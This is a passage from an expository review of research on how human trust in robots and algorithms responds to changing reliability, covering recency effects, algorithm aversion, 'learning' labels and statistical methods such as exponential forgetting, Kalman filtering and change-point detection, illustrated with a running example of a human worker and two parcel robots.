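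Later papers describe the effect of timing differently. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) write in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* that experiments by Desai's group showed early failures left trust dramatically lower than later ones. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues report in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* that people in the 2012 study were slightly more likely to take control from the robot when the drop came in the middle or late in the run, but that the data were too weak to establish the difference. Both descriptions could be right, since one concerns trust and the other reliance.

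The answer can also depend on how a researcher summarises trust. In a 2013 follow-up, Desai's group asked people about their trust at regular intervals and found that it fell steeply after a drop in reliability and recovered slowly. Suppose a failure lowers trust by 30 points and each later success restores half a point. In a run of 60 tasks, a failure on the tenth leaves trust 5 points down at the end and about 15 points down on average across the run. A failure on the fiftieth leaves it 25 points down at the end but only about 5 on average. The early failure is therefore worse for average trust and the late one is worse for final trust, even though people reacted to both in the same way.

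Psychologists call the extra influence of early events primacy and that of late events recency. As evidence of primacy, Luebbers and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Xu and Howard, in which first impressions of a robot affected trust in its advice even after people had seen it malfunction. Work by Chen and colleagues suggests how a first impression can last. They had people clear a table together with a robot arm. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves. Leaving the wine glass to the robot earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 9 if it broke the glass, so leaving it made sense only for someone who thought the robot had at least a 75 percent chance of success. There was no penalty for dropping a plastic bottle.

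When the robot went for the glass first, people with little initial trust often stopped it, although the robot could handle every object. A planning program that took trust into account moved the bottles first and the glass later, and people stepped in less. Someone who takes every glass away from the robot never sees it carry one, so they get no evidence that could reduce their distrust. People in the Dalhousie experiments may have done something similar by ignoring the aid.

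In Chen and colleagues' model, the average level of trust after an event is

α × (trust before the event) + β,

where α and β depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was interrupted. An early event can therefore affect later trust only through the trust it leaves behind. If α were 0.9 for every outcome, the effect of any one event would shrink to about 35 percent of its original size after ten more events. With values like these, a first impression fades unless it also changes what the person does, and hence what they get to see.

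The best evidence for recency comes from Luebbers and colleagues, who varied only the order of a robot's successes and failures. Each of 53 people watched six videos of a robot arm delivering parts for a flat-pack table. The robot succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. People rated its competence after each video, played a short memory game, and then gave an overall rating. The figures are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

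| Order | Ratings after each video | Rating recalled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first, successes last | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Successes first, failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The groups rated the robot similarly while they were watching it. Afterwards, those who had seen it fail last remembered it as much less competent and trusted it less (2.59, against about 3.7 in the other two groups). Seeing it succeed last did not raise ratings in the same way, since that group remembered the robot almost exactly as they had rated it while watching.

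Luebbers and colleagues found no sign of primacy, but their test was weak. They compared the group that saw the failures first with the group that saw them in the middle (about 18 people each). The first group's final two videos both showed full successes, while the second group's showed a partial success and a full one. The first group's slightly better ending could have offset the effect of seeing the failures first.

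These results conflict less than they seem to. Luebbers and colleagues' participants saw every outcome, whatever they thought of the robot, and had to sum up the whole series from memory, which favours the most recent outcomes. In Chen and colleagues' game, people acted on their trust, so their choices partly determined what evidence they saw. Xu and Howard's result is harder to explain this way, because their participants did see the later malfunctions. But a first impression can have a lasting influence even if the last impression has a larger one, and an experiment would have to vary both to compare them.

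People asked for a judgement at the end can also give more weight to what they saw first than to what they saw last. In an experiment that Luebbers and colleagues describe, people watched a video of an ultimate frisbee player whose skills were shown from worst to best or from best to worst. Those who judged the player only at the end gave more weight to the beginning, while those who gave a rating after each skill did not. Ratings made along the way therefore probably depend less on order than ratings made from memory.

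A supervisor who sees every parcel and forms her opinion on the last evening will probably rate the learning robot well and the human badly, even though their totals differ by only six. If she stops watching the learning robot after its first block, she may keep thinking that it often drops things.

### Whether people notice

Distrust of an improved machine may persist because people have not noticed the improvement. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice changes in reliability. In virtual reality, twenty students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, at four seconds per object, with a reliability of 25, 50 or 75 percent. They pressed a button once they felt they knew how reliable it was, and its reliability then rose, fell or stayed the same. They pressed again when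 they noticed a change and a third time when they were confident of the new level, then said whether it was higher or lower. At each step they could also answer that nothing had changed.

The students gave the right answer 67 percent of the time when reliability changed by 50 points, 48 percent when it changed by 25 points, and 36 percent when it didn't change, which is hardly better than guessing among three answers. They decided after a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition, and those who watched for longer were more accurate.

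Furuya and colleagues compare the students' judgements with simply counting successes. A robot that has improved from 50 to 75 percent will succeed with at least four of the next six objects 83 percent of the time, whereas the students recognised that improvement only half the time. But this comparison overstates how well counting works, because a robot that had stayed at 50 percent would also succeed with at least four of six about 34 percent of the time, and someone counting would wrongly conclude that it had improved. No method works well with six objects. When the learning robot improves from 70 to 80 percent, its average rises from 4.9 to 5.6 successes in seven tasks.

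Students took about as long to report a rise in reliability as a fall, with medians of 16.4 and 15.4 seconds. Furuya and colleagues had expected students to detect falls faster, because failures affect trust more. If the result holds in other tasks, the stronger effect of failures on trust does not come from people noticing declines sooner.

People are better at detecting declines when they have more time. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. During training, the aid was right 75 or 90 percent of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and people pressed a button if they thought it had got worse for good. Tan and colleagues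 fitted a statistical model to these reports. It implies the following chances that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials.

| Actual drop | None | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid started at 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| Aid started at 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the drop at which half of such judgements would be reports of failure. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90. They suggest that a good start makes people more likely to dismiss later errors as chance. But nearly a third of people would have reported a decline in the worse aid when there was none, so its lower threshold doesn't show that they were better at detecting its declines. People distinguished real drops from imaginary ones more clearly with the better aid. One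 likely reason is that a five-point drop increases the errors of a 90 percent aid by half, from 10 to 15 per 100, but those of a 75 percent aid by only a fifth.

A supervisor may therefore be slow to suspect a worker with an excellent early record, such as the human, who starts at 95 and loses only one or two points per block. Tan and colleagues asked their participants to look for a decline, so someone with other work to do would probably take longer to notice one.

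People can also notice that a machine's reliability has changed without judging its level correctly. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines separately how sensitive and how well calibrated people's estimates are as they gain experience with an aid and as its errors become more or less conspicuous. For example, a supervisor who estimated the learning robot's reliability at 50 percent in the first block and 77 percent in the last would be perfectly sensitive to its improvement but 20 points too low both times.

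### Noticing without forgiving

If people fail to trust improved machines only because they don't notice the improvement, showing them each result should solve the problem. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships on a map with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. In one experiment, the adviser's reliability switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships. In another, it started at 90 percent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 ships, then returned to 90 percent for the last 80.

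The students' estimates of the adviser's reliability moved in the right direction but lagged behind its true reliability. After a bad spell, their estimates stayed lower than they would otherwise have been, even when the students could see that the adviser was doing well again. Failing to notice the recovery therefore cannot fully explain lasting distrust. The most recent results also had a large influence on each new estimate. People can thus respond strongly to recent results and still trust the adviser less after a bad spell, if a few successes raise their estimates quickly but not all the way back.

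A student who has seen an adviser fail badly once has reason to think it could happen again, so a cautious estimate may not be a refusal to forgive. Someone who refused to forgive the machine would believe it is now reliable and still not trust it. The ship experiments offer only slight evidence of this. Students generally accepted advice more readily the further their estimate of the adviser exceeded their confidence in their own answers, but after a bad spell, their acceptance of advice no longer followed their estimates.

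The people who bet on the bottle robot recovered their confidence after only two successes. The most obvious difference is that they had seen at most one failure, whereas the ship adviser made between 12 and 28 mistakes during its 40-ship slump, depending on the condition. One failure can look like an accident if successes follow it, but a dozen make the machine itself look unreliable. The bettors also had money at stake on the next attempt, which may have made them think about what the robot would do now rather than what it had done before.

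The Dalhousie participants more likely failed to notice the aid's improvement than held its past against it, because they had no feedback and even a perfect aid would have seemed to them to make mistakes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) covers the role of feedback when an aid's reliability changes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by repeating the rise from 50 to 100 percent and showing half the participants the aid's score after each block. All participants would estimate how many of the next 50 pictures the aid would get right and rate how much they trusted it. If seeing the scores raised both the estimates and trust, people had not known that the aid was better. If it raised only the estimates, they knew and held the aid's past against it. A supervisor can get the same feedback by recording each worker's successes per block and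 checking the latest figures before she decides whom to trust with the next block.

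## Whether evidence that a machine learns should raise trust in it

In the soil-sample and ship experiments, advisers became more or less reliable, but nobody presented them as machines that learn. A person who knows that a machine learns may read its record differently, because early failures could come from inexperience that will pass. Whether knowing this should raise trust depends on how good the evidence of learning is and whether the person needs the machine for the next task or for later ones.

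### Who people think can learn

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people bet a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Participants in some studies forecast how well business students had done, based on their applications, while those in others forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts had been, the human's, both, or neither.

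The model forecast more accurately than the human in every study. Human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about states. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, and in most of the studies this included people who had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call the preference for a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

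Participants also compared the two forecasters on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Average ratings were between 3.6 and 3.9 for both learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. Participants thus believed the human was more able to improve, and they were right about this model, which analysts had built from past data and then left unchanged. In 1979, when forecasting formulas were generally fixed, the psychologist Robyn Dawes had discussed the objection that algorithms cannot learn. The belief persisted after formulas were no longer generally fixed. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports a survey of 200 people on how much humans and algorithms can learn while doing a task. On a scale from 1 to 7, humans scored 5.8 and algorithms 4.6 for recommending medical treatment, with a similar gap for judging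 personality.

An ability to improve is worth nothing when there is too little time to use it, so even if humans learn better than models, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had little reason to bet on a human. They bet on either a single forecast or ten forecasts with no feedback in between, so the human had no chance to learn from mistakes. Earlier practice had not helped much either. In the study where all 206 participants practised with feedback, their average error was 29.1 percentile points over 15 practice forecasts and 28.6 over the ten that counted, while the model's was 22.6 in both.

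Inflated expectations may explain part of the aversion. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only six. After seeing its results, people had good reason to think less of the model, but not to bet on a human who could place only two.

People do not always reject algorithms, even after seeing them make errors. In six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, people forecast share prices for 40 rounds with help from a program that was right 70 percent of the time. They used it more as the rounds went on, although it had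 not improved. Feedback had given them a more realistic view of their own forecasting ability.

### An adviser seen to improve

If people avoid algorithms because they think algorithms cannot learn, seeing one learn should make them more willing to use it. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people recruited online, who played a call-centre manager forecasting the number of calls on a given day. Participants knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and saw the date, recent sales and web traffic, and whether a promotion was running. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth forecast, whose accuracy partly determined their pay. In that round they gave an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own.

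The outcome was the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 5,000 calls, hears 6,000 and settles on 5,600 gives the advice a weight of 60 percent.

The instructions described the adviser as either prediction software or an industry expert. Some participants met the adviser only in the ninth round. Others saw its estimate and the true number of calls in every practice round. For some of these participants the adviser's errors shrank steadily, and for the rest they went up and down with no overall decline. The software and the expert gave identical estimates. The table shows the average weight of advice in each of the six groups.

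| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen, not improving | Seen improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

People who had watched the software make errors without improving gave its advice much less weight than people who had never seen it work, and significantly less than people who had watched it improve.

The comparisons between software and expert are less certain. The 24-point gap for advisers that did not improve was only marginally significant, and the gaps in the other two columns were not significant. Individual weights varied widely, partly because Berger and colleagues kept values below 0 and above 100 percent, so even a gap of ten points could easily be chance, and so could the expert's apparent loss from improving. But the effect of improvement differed significantly between software and expert. This fits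 the idea that people already assume a human can learn, so only a machine gains from showing that it can.

### Whether the extra reliance was justified

The improving adviser had a higher average error than the other adviser, 6.3 percent against 5.5 percent. Berger and colleagues set both errors at 4.5 percent in the last practice round so that a strong reaction to the latest result could not explain a preference for the improving adviser. But the two records still support different forecasts for the ninth round.

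The improving adviser's error rates over the eight rounds were 12.0, 7.8, 6.2, 5.5, 5.1, 4.8, 4.6 and 4.5 percent. The drop from one round to the next had shrunk from 4.2 points to 0.1, so a sensible forecast for the ninth round was about 4.4 or 4.5 percent. The other adviser's error rates ranged from 4.5 to 6.3 percent with no clear trend, so its average of 5.5 percent was a better forecast than its last round, which was its best. A rational observer would therefore have expected the improving adviser's error rate to be about one percentage point lower, or about 50 fewer wrong calls on an average day.

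A standard formula shows roughly how much extra weight this deserves. If a person and an adviser both make unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weight for the adviser is

w = P² / (P² + A²),

where P is the size of the person's typical error and A the size of the adviser's. In a pretest, people's errors averaged 5.5 percent. With that figure, the adviser that did not improve deserves a weight of 50 percent and the improving one about 60 percent. Participants gave the software 40 and 64 percent. The gap between the two groups was larger than the formula supports, mainly because people seem to have relied too little on the software that did not improve.

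Errors probably weren't independent, though, because people and advisers used the same information about each day. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight on advice would be 50 percent for an adviser that didn't improve and about 70 percent for one that did. That gap is close to the one Berger and colleagues found. Participants were right to rely more on the improving software, and may have been about right on how much more.

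In the fourth block, the fixed robot and the learning robot both scored 90. The learning robot has the lower average, but it will score 93 in the next block, so evidence of learning justifies three more points of trust for that block. That evidence is useful mostly because it gives the supervisor a reason to disregard the learning robot's initial score of 70.

Berger and colleagues' participants had little reason to expect much further improvement, since the curve had almost flattened, and they had only one forecast left to make. Over a longer period, past improvement might also matter because software that has adjusted to one client's callers may adjust again when their habits change, and because early errors that have disappeared were probably not due to a permanent fault. Participants could not be sure of either after eight rounds, because a run of easier days would also have reduced the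 errors.

Improvement is harder to see in a list of successes and failures than in a smooth curve. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people lists of eight outcomes and asked whether they would count on the next one being a success. Depending on the group, the lists supposedly came from AI models predicting share prices, humans doing the same, or dice. Participants were 56 percentage points more likely to count on an AI with mostly successes than on one with mostly failures, and the difference for humans was 61 points. Whether the successes came early or late made almost no difference on average. Ignoring the order is sensible for share-price forecasts, where there may be little to learn, but a supervisor who judged the learning robot this way would miss its improvement.

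Participants then chose an AI or a human as the source of one more list. About 82 percent of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, as did about 82 percent of those who had seen human forecasts and about 57 percent of those who had seen AI forecasts. All three groups had seen the same outcomes, half of them failures. So a mediocre record made people less willing to choose the AI again. The same record did not make people less willing to choose the human, but so few chose the human anyway that the share had little room to fall.

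### Improvement that people only hear about

Buyers more often read about a machine's progress than watch it for eight rounds before deciding. Reich and colleagues gave people written track records for an algorithm or a psychologist that evaluated personality. The flat record listed 80 percent of evaluations as correct, while the improving one listed 60 percent for the first three months, 70 percent for the first six months and 80 percent for the first year. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the algorithm was 4.48 with the flat record and 5.00 with the improving one. Trust in the psychologist was nearly the same with both, at 4.96 and 4.97.

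An algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time over its first six months and 80 percent over its first year must have been right about 90 percent of the time in the second six months, if it did the same amount of work each month. Someone who notices this has good reason to trust it more than an algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time throughout. But if they read each figure as the algorithm's accuracy at that date, they would expect about 80 percent from both, and perhaps expect the improving one to improve a little more.

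A later study with 800 people avoided the problem by using separate periods. In one version, an algorithm that chose art for an online gallery had sold 65 percent of its choices over two years. In the other, it had sold 55 percent two years earlier, 60 percent the year before and 65 percent so far in the current year, which gave it a lower average but the same latest figure. People rated their preference on a scale where 0 meant wanting a human curator to choose, 50 meant no preference and 100 meant wanting the algorithm to choose. The improving algorithm scored 47.7 and the one with the flat record scored 41.0. The result did not change when people had a chance to receive a print of the chosen piece. Improvement made the algorithm more acceptable, but on average people still leaned towards the curator.

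Knowing an algorithm's accuracy may matter more to people than knowing that it improves. In another of these studies, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, believing that an accurate choice could win them a dollar. They knew nothing about the psychologist's record. When they also knew nothing about the algorithm's, 26.7 percent chose it. A flat record of 80 percent correct raised this to 50.5 percent, and the improving record raised it to 66.3 percent. The flat record produced more than half of the total gain.

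### The word "learning" on its own

Reich and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed only the program's name. They asked 200 people to choose between estimating the quality of an artwork themselves and leaving it to the program, and gave them no track record for it. When the program was called an "algorithm", 43.6 percent chose it, and when it was called a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7 percent did.

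In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), Chacón, Kausel and colleagues tested a "learning" label in five studies with 1,167 participants, who did financial or healthcare tasks with money at stake. People used labelled algorithms more than unlabelled ones, and their use of the labelled ones rose more once the accuracy of the advice had improved beyond a threshold. The label may help people recognise real progress, since they can take a run of good advice as a sign of learning when they might otherwise put it down to luck.

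People may see a machine improve, hear a seller describe its improvement or read a label that just says it learns, and these differ greatly in strength as evidence. A series of shrinking errors is evidence of improvement because a machine that was not improving would be unlikely to produce it. A seller's description of the same series is nearly as good if the figures are accurate and complete, but a seller can choose a convenient starting date or leave out a bad month. A label is evidence only to the extent that sellers are more likely to put it on machines that improve than on machines that do not.

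Suppose half of the parcel robots on the market improve in use. If sellers put the label on 90 percent of these and on 60 percent of the others, a labelled robot has a 60 percent chance of improving. If sellers label every robot, the chance stays at 50 percent. Sellers have a strong incentive to label every robot when one word can raise the share of people who choose a product by 23 percentage points.

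An accurate "learning" label can still mislead, because it contains no information about how reliable the machine is now. A supervisor who, because of the label, expected 90 successes from the learning robot in its first block would overtrust it by 20 points. If a machine already has an excellent record, evidence that it is still changing can be a reason for caution, since retraining sometimes makes a robot worse and its past results then become a weaker guide to its future ones.

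People can lose money when they trust a machine more but it is no more accurate. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold people advice on share prices from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. People were willing to pay most for the algorithms' advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although it was no more accurate, so they overpaid. The study did not test labels that say an algorithm learns, but it suggests that a label designed to overcome aversion to algorithms may now reach many people who already trust them too much. A seller who wants trust to match accuracy would do better to print recent success rates next to the label, with the number of tasks used to calculate each rate.

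### After a mistake by a human or a robot teammate

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) found that people forgave a robot's mistake more readily than a human's. Researchers often expect the reverse, on the theory that people expect machines to be nearly faultless. Forty people built block structures in three rounds by following a teammate's instructions. Half were paired with a person working for the experimenter, and half with a humanlike robot called Navel. In the second round the teammate left out a block. Before the third round, which went well, the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. The table gives average ratings after each round, with overall trust as the average of the other three measures.

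| | Round 1 | Round 2 (mistake) | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust: human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall trust: robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence: human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence: robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Goodwill: human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Goodwill: robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely: human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to rely: robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

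Overall trust fell by 1.31 points after the human's mistake and by only 0.33 after the robot's. But people judged the mistake itself similarly, and ratings of competence fell by about two points for both. Almost all of the difference comes from the other two measures, goodwill and willingness to rely. People thought the robot had little goodwill at first, and their ratings of its goodwill rose even in the round with the mistake. They had been much more willing to rely on the human, so that rating had further to fall. Guo attributes the pattern mainly to these different starting points.

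The same reasoning may explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found the reverse. Their participants began with more confidence in the model than in the human, then lost confidence in the model. If so, how far trust falls after a mistake depends more on how much people had expected than on whether a machine or a person made the mistake.

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, also found little sign that people judge robots more harshly. Their 44 participants lent real money to a human or robot partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze and was supposed to share the proceeds. Depending on the group, the partner performed badly, broke a promise or favoured itself in two rounds. Ratings of trustworthiness fell about equally for humans and robots, but afterwards people lent more to the robot. Alarcon and colleagues warn that the sample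 was too small for firm conclusions. The robot also sat beside the participant while the human partner was in another room, which could have affected the loans.

In Guo's experiment, trust in the robot ended higher than it began. All participants got both the apology and a faultless third round, so it isn't clear which restored their trust. The promise to do better is like a learning label, because a teammate can make it whether or not anything has changed. The third round is only weak evidence of learning, because a teammate that never learns and fails one round in three will still get the next round right two times in three. Some participants asked the robot how it had missed the block, and one doubted that it had understood what went wrong. A supervisor with the same doubt can have the robot repeat the task it failed, and similar tasks, several times before relying on it again.

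## How trust should follow performance that is changing

When a robot's reliability is constant, the supervisor needs only its total score, but when its reliability changes, the order of its scores matters too. A robot that scores 80 and then 100 has the same total as one that scores 100 and then 80, but few people would expect the two to do equally well in the next block.

How much an old result should count depends on how fast reliability moves. Suppose a worker's true reliability shifts at random between blocks, and the variance of these shifts is *v*. Each block's score also differs from the true reliability by chance, with variance *s*. A score from *n* blocks ago then differs from the worker's current reliability with variance

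s + n·v.

At 90 percent reliability, the score for a block of 100 tasks has a standard deviation of three successes, so its variance, *s*, is 9. If reliability never shifts, a score from ten blocks ago is as good a guide to current reliability as a new one. If reliability typically shifts by one point per block, the variance of the shift, *v*, is 1, and the old score's variance is 19, about twice that of a new score. If it typically shifts by five points, the old score's variance is 259, which makes it almost useless.

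### Forecasting the sixth block

The simplest way to favour recent results is exponential forgetting. It multiplies a result's weight by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step into the past:

estimate = (x_t + γ·x_(t−1) + γ²·x_(t−2) + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …),

where x_t is the latest score. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) uses this average to choose between options whose success rates change. With γ at 1 it is the ordinary average, and with γ at 0.5 each block counts half as much as the one after it.

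Suppose the supervisor has seen five blocks and wants to forecast the sixth. She could average all five equally, use an average that gives each block half the weight of the one after it, or assume that the change from the fourth block to the fifth will repeat.

| | Human | Fixed robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five blocks | 93.0 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Halving the weight of each older block | 91.8 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
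| Extending the last step of the trend | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| Actual score in block 6 | 90 | 90 | 95 |

Forgetting removes more than half of the forecast error for the learning robot, but the robot still ranks last when it is about to do best. Faster forgetting would not solve this, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest score in it. No choice of γ gives a forecast above 93. If a worker improves steadily by *d* points per block, the forecast for the next block ends up too low by *d*/(1 − γ) points, which is 2*d* when γ is 0.5. Even a supervisor who looks only at the latest block forecasts *d* points too low. For a worker in decline, the forecast is too high, which is why the human is still overrated by almost two points with forgetting.

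Extending the trend does best here partly because the scores in the table, unlike real scores, don't vary by chance. If the fixed robot's scores did vary by chance, the standard error of its forecast would be 1.3 points with the ordinary average, 1.8 with halved weights and 6.7 with the extended trend. Scores of 88 and then 92 in successive blocks would be quite normal for it, but the forecast from the extended trend would be 96.

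Trends also end, so a forecast that extends one too far can be impossible. If a supervisor projects the learning robot's last gain forward three blocks instead of one, she forecasts 102 successes out of 100 in the eighth block. The robot's gains so far were 10, 6, 4 and 3 points, each roughly two thirds of the one before. If she expected the next gain to shrink in the same way, she would forecast 95 for the sixth block, which is correct. She could also combine the methods by estimating the trend from several blocks and shrinking it towards zero when the record is short or noisy.

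### Choosing how fast to forget

A Kalman filter works out how much weight a new result deserves. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give its equations. Let *m* be the current estimate of reliability, *w* the variance of the error in that estimate, and *x* the new score. Then

k = (w + v) / (w + v + s),

new m = m + k(x − m),

new w = (1 − k)(w + v).

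The learning rate *k* is the share of the gap between the old estimate and the new score that the estimate moves. It is higher when reliability moves faster (a larger *v*) and lower when scores are noisier (a larger *s*). If *v* stays the same, *k* settles at a constant value, and from then on the filter is equivalent to exponential forgetting with γ equal to 1 − k. For blocks of 100 tasks at about 90 percent reliability, it settles at these values:

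| Typical change in reliability per block | Weight of the newest block |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 28% |
| 2.1 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 78% |

Halving the weight of each older block is therefore right for a worker whose reliability changes randomly by about two points per block. With that setting, the filter gives 89.3 for the learning robot's first five blocks, close to the 89.7 in the earlier table. It falls behind for the same reason, which is that it allows for random changes but not for a trend. Engineers can extend the filter to estimate how fast reliability is improving as well as its current level, although a short record gives little information about the speed.

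The filter's main advantage over a fixed γ is that it adapts to the amount of evidence. A new robot's first scores change the estimate a lot, and so do the first scores after a gap, because *w* grows while no scores are recorded.

To use the filter, the supervisor has to know whether scores vary because reliability is changing or because of luck. Piray and Daw note that both make results more variable but call for opposite responses. The order of the scores helps to tell them apart, because real change makes neighbouring scores similar and luck does not. Scores of 94, 86, 93, 87 and 90 look like luck around a steady 90. The same scores in the order 94, 93, 90, 87 and 86 look like a decline, since only one of the 120 possible orders falls at every step. Piray and Daw suggest that people with anxiety may be poor at recognising luck and so mistake it for change. A supervisor who made this mistake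 would revise her trust after every bad morning.

The problem is easier when the results are counts of successes, because the effect of luck can be calculated from the success rate and the number of tasks, at least if failures don't come in clusters. The speed of change may also vary, as when a robot learns quickly at first and slowly later. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* describes a filter that updates its estimate of *v* after every result.

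### Sudden changes

Forgetting and filtering suit gradual change, such as a person tiring, but a software update or a new gripper can change a robot's reliability suddenly. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a hypothetical stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A forecaster with a fixed learning rate predicts the price accurately until the jump but poorly just after it.

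Change-point detection asks when the last sudden change happened. In the method of Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, each possible answer is a run length *r*, the number of results since that change. With every new result, each run either grows by one or ends. If changes come once in λ tasks on average, whatever the time since the last one, the chance of ending is 1/λ. The method then gives more probability to the run lengths that predicted the new result well, and forecasts with

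P(next result) = Σ P(next result | the last r results) · P(r | all results),

summing over all values of *r*.

The calculation is short when there is only one likely date. Suppose a robot has succeeded with 90 of 100 tasks, its maker installs an update, and it then succeeds with 12 of the next 20. With a uniform prior for each reliability, the probability of a particular series of *a* successes and *b* failures is

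M(a, b) = a!·b! / (a + b + 1)!.

The results are about 28 times as likely if reliability changed as if it didn't, since M(90, 10) · M(12, 8) / M(102, 18) ≈ 28. If the supervisor believed beforehand that one update in ten changes reliability, the probability of a change is now 76 percent. She should put the chance of success on the next task at about 65 percent, between the 59 percent she would expect if she were sure of a change and the 84 percent if she were sure there had been none. If the robot had instead succeeded on 18 of the 20 tasks, the probability of a change would have fallen to 2 percent.

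Adams and MacKay assume that performance after a change is independent of performance before it, an assumption that is too strict for many software updates.

Forgetting at a fixed rate can work poorly when performance changes abruptly. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) tested different values of γ, which sets how quickly old results are forgotten, in simulations where a program chose repeatedly between options. When success rates changed smoothly, whether slowly or quickly, the program's losses also varied smoothly with γ. In one environment with abrupt changes, losses were highest at a γ of 0.95 and lower when the program remembered everything, which the paper describes as surprising.

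### Whether to wait for evidence of change

A supervisor who forgets old results when nothing has changed loses good evidence. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) measured this loss in simulations of the same kind. Its program keeps two records for each option. The long record counts every result equally, while the short one multiplies its old counts by 0.995 each round, for a memory of about 200 rounds. The short record can affect choices only after the evidence for a change, calculated much as in the update example, passes a threshold. The paper compared this program with one that uses the short record as soon as recent results disagree with the long one, and another that always counts every result equally. The table shows how many successes per 100 choices each program lost compared with always choosing the best option.

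| | Never forgets | Waits for evidence | Doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Changing success rates, main test set | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Changing success rates, cases from earlier research | 21.6 | 15.3 | 14.1 |

In the main test set, discounting old results too readily was worse than never discounting them, even though success rates did change. In the cases from earlier research, waiting for evidence of change did slightly worse than discounting at once, and never discounting did far worse than either. The best policy therefore depends on how much performance changes, which a supervisor can partly know in advance. She has good reason to wait for evidence before discounting the fixed robot's record. With a robot that retrains every night, or a person at the end of a long shift, she should expect change and start discounting at once.

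### How people's trust moves, in models

Researchers have fitted similar rules to people's reported trust. Guo and Yang tested their Beta model, in which successes and failures can have different weights, on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The model used each person's reports from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that to predict the rest, with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100. Two older models had errors of 10 and 14. The Beta model worked for most participants but did poorly with a group whose trust swung up and down and with a few people who reported almost no trust throughout.

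In the Beta model, each result moves trust less than the one before. This is right for a robot whose reliability is constant, as Guo and Yang assume, but wrong for one that learns. If failures also count for more than successes, the learning robot's early failures lower trust even further, and they never fade. With weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, trust after five blocks would be about 84 percent for the human, 78 for the fixed robot and 67 for the learning robot. The learning robot would be 17 points behind the human, compared with 9 in the plain average, just before a block in which it does five points better. Guo and Yang call for tests with robots that improve.

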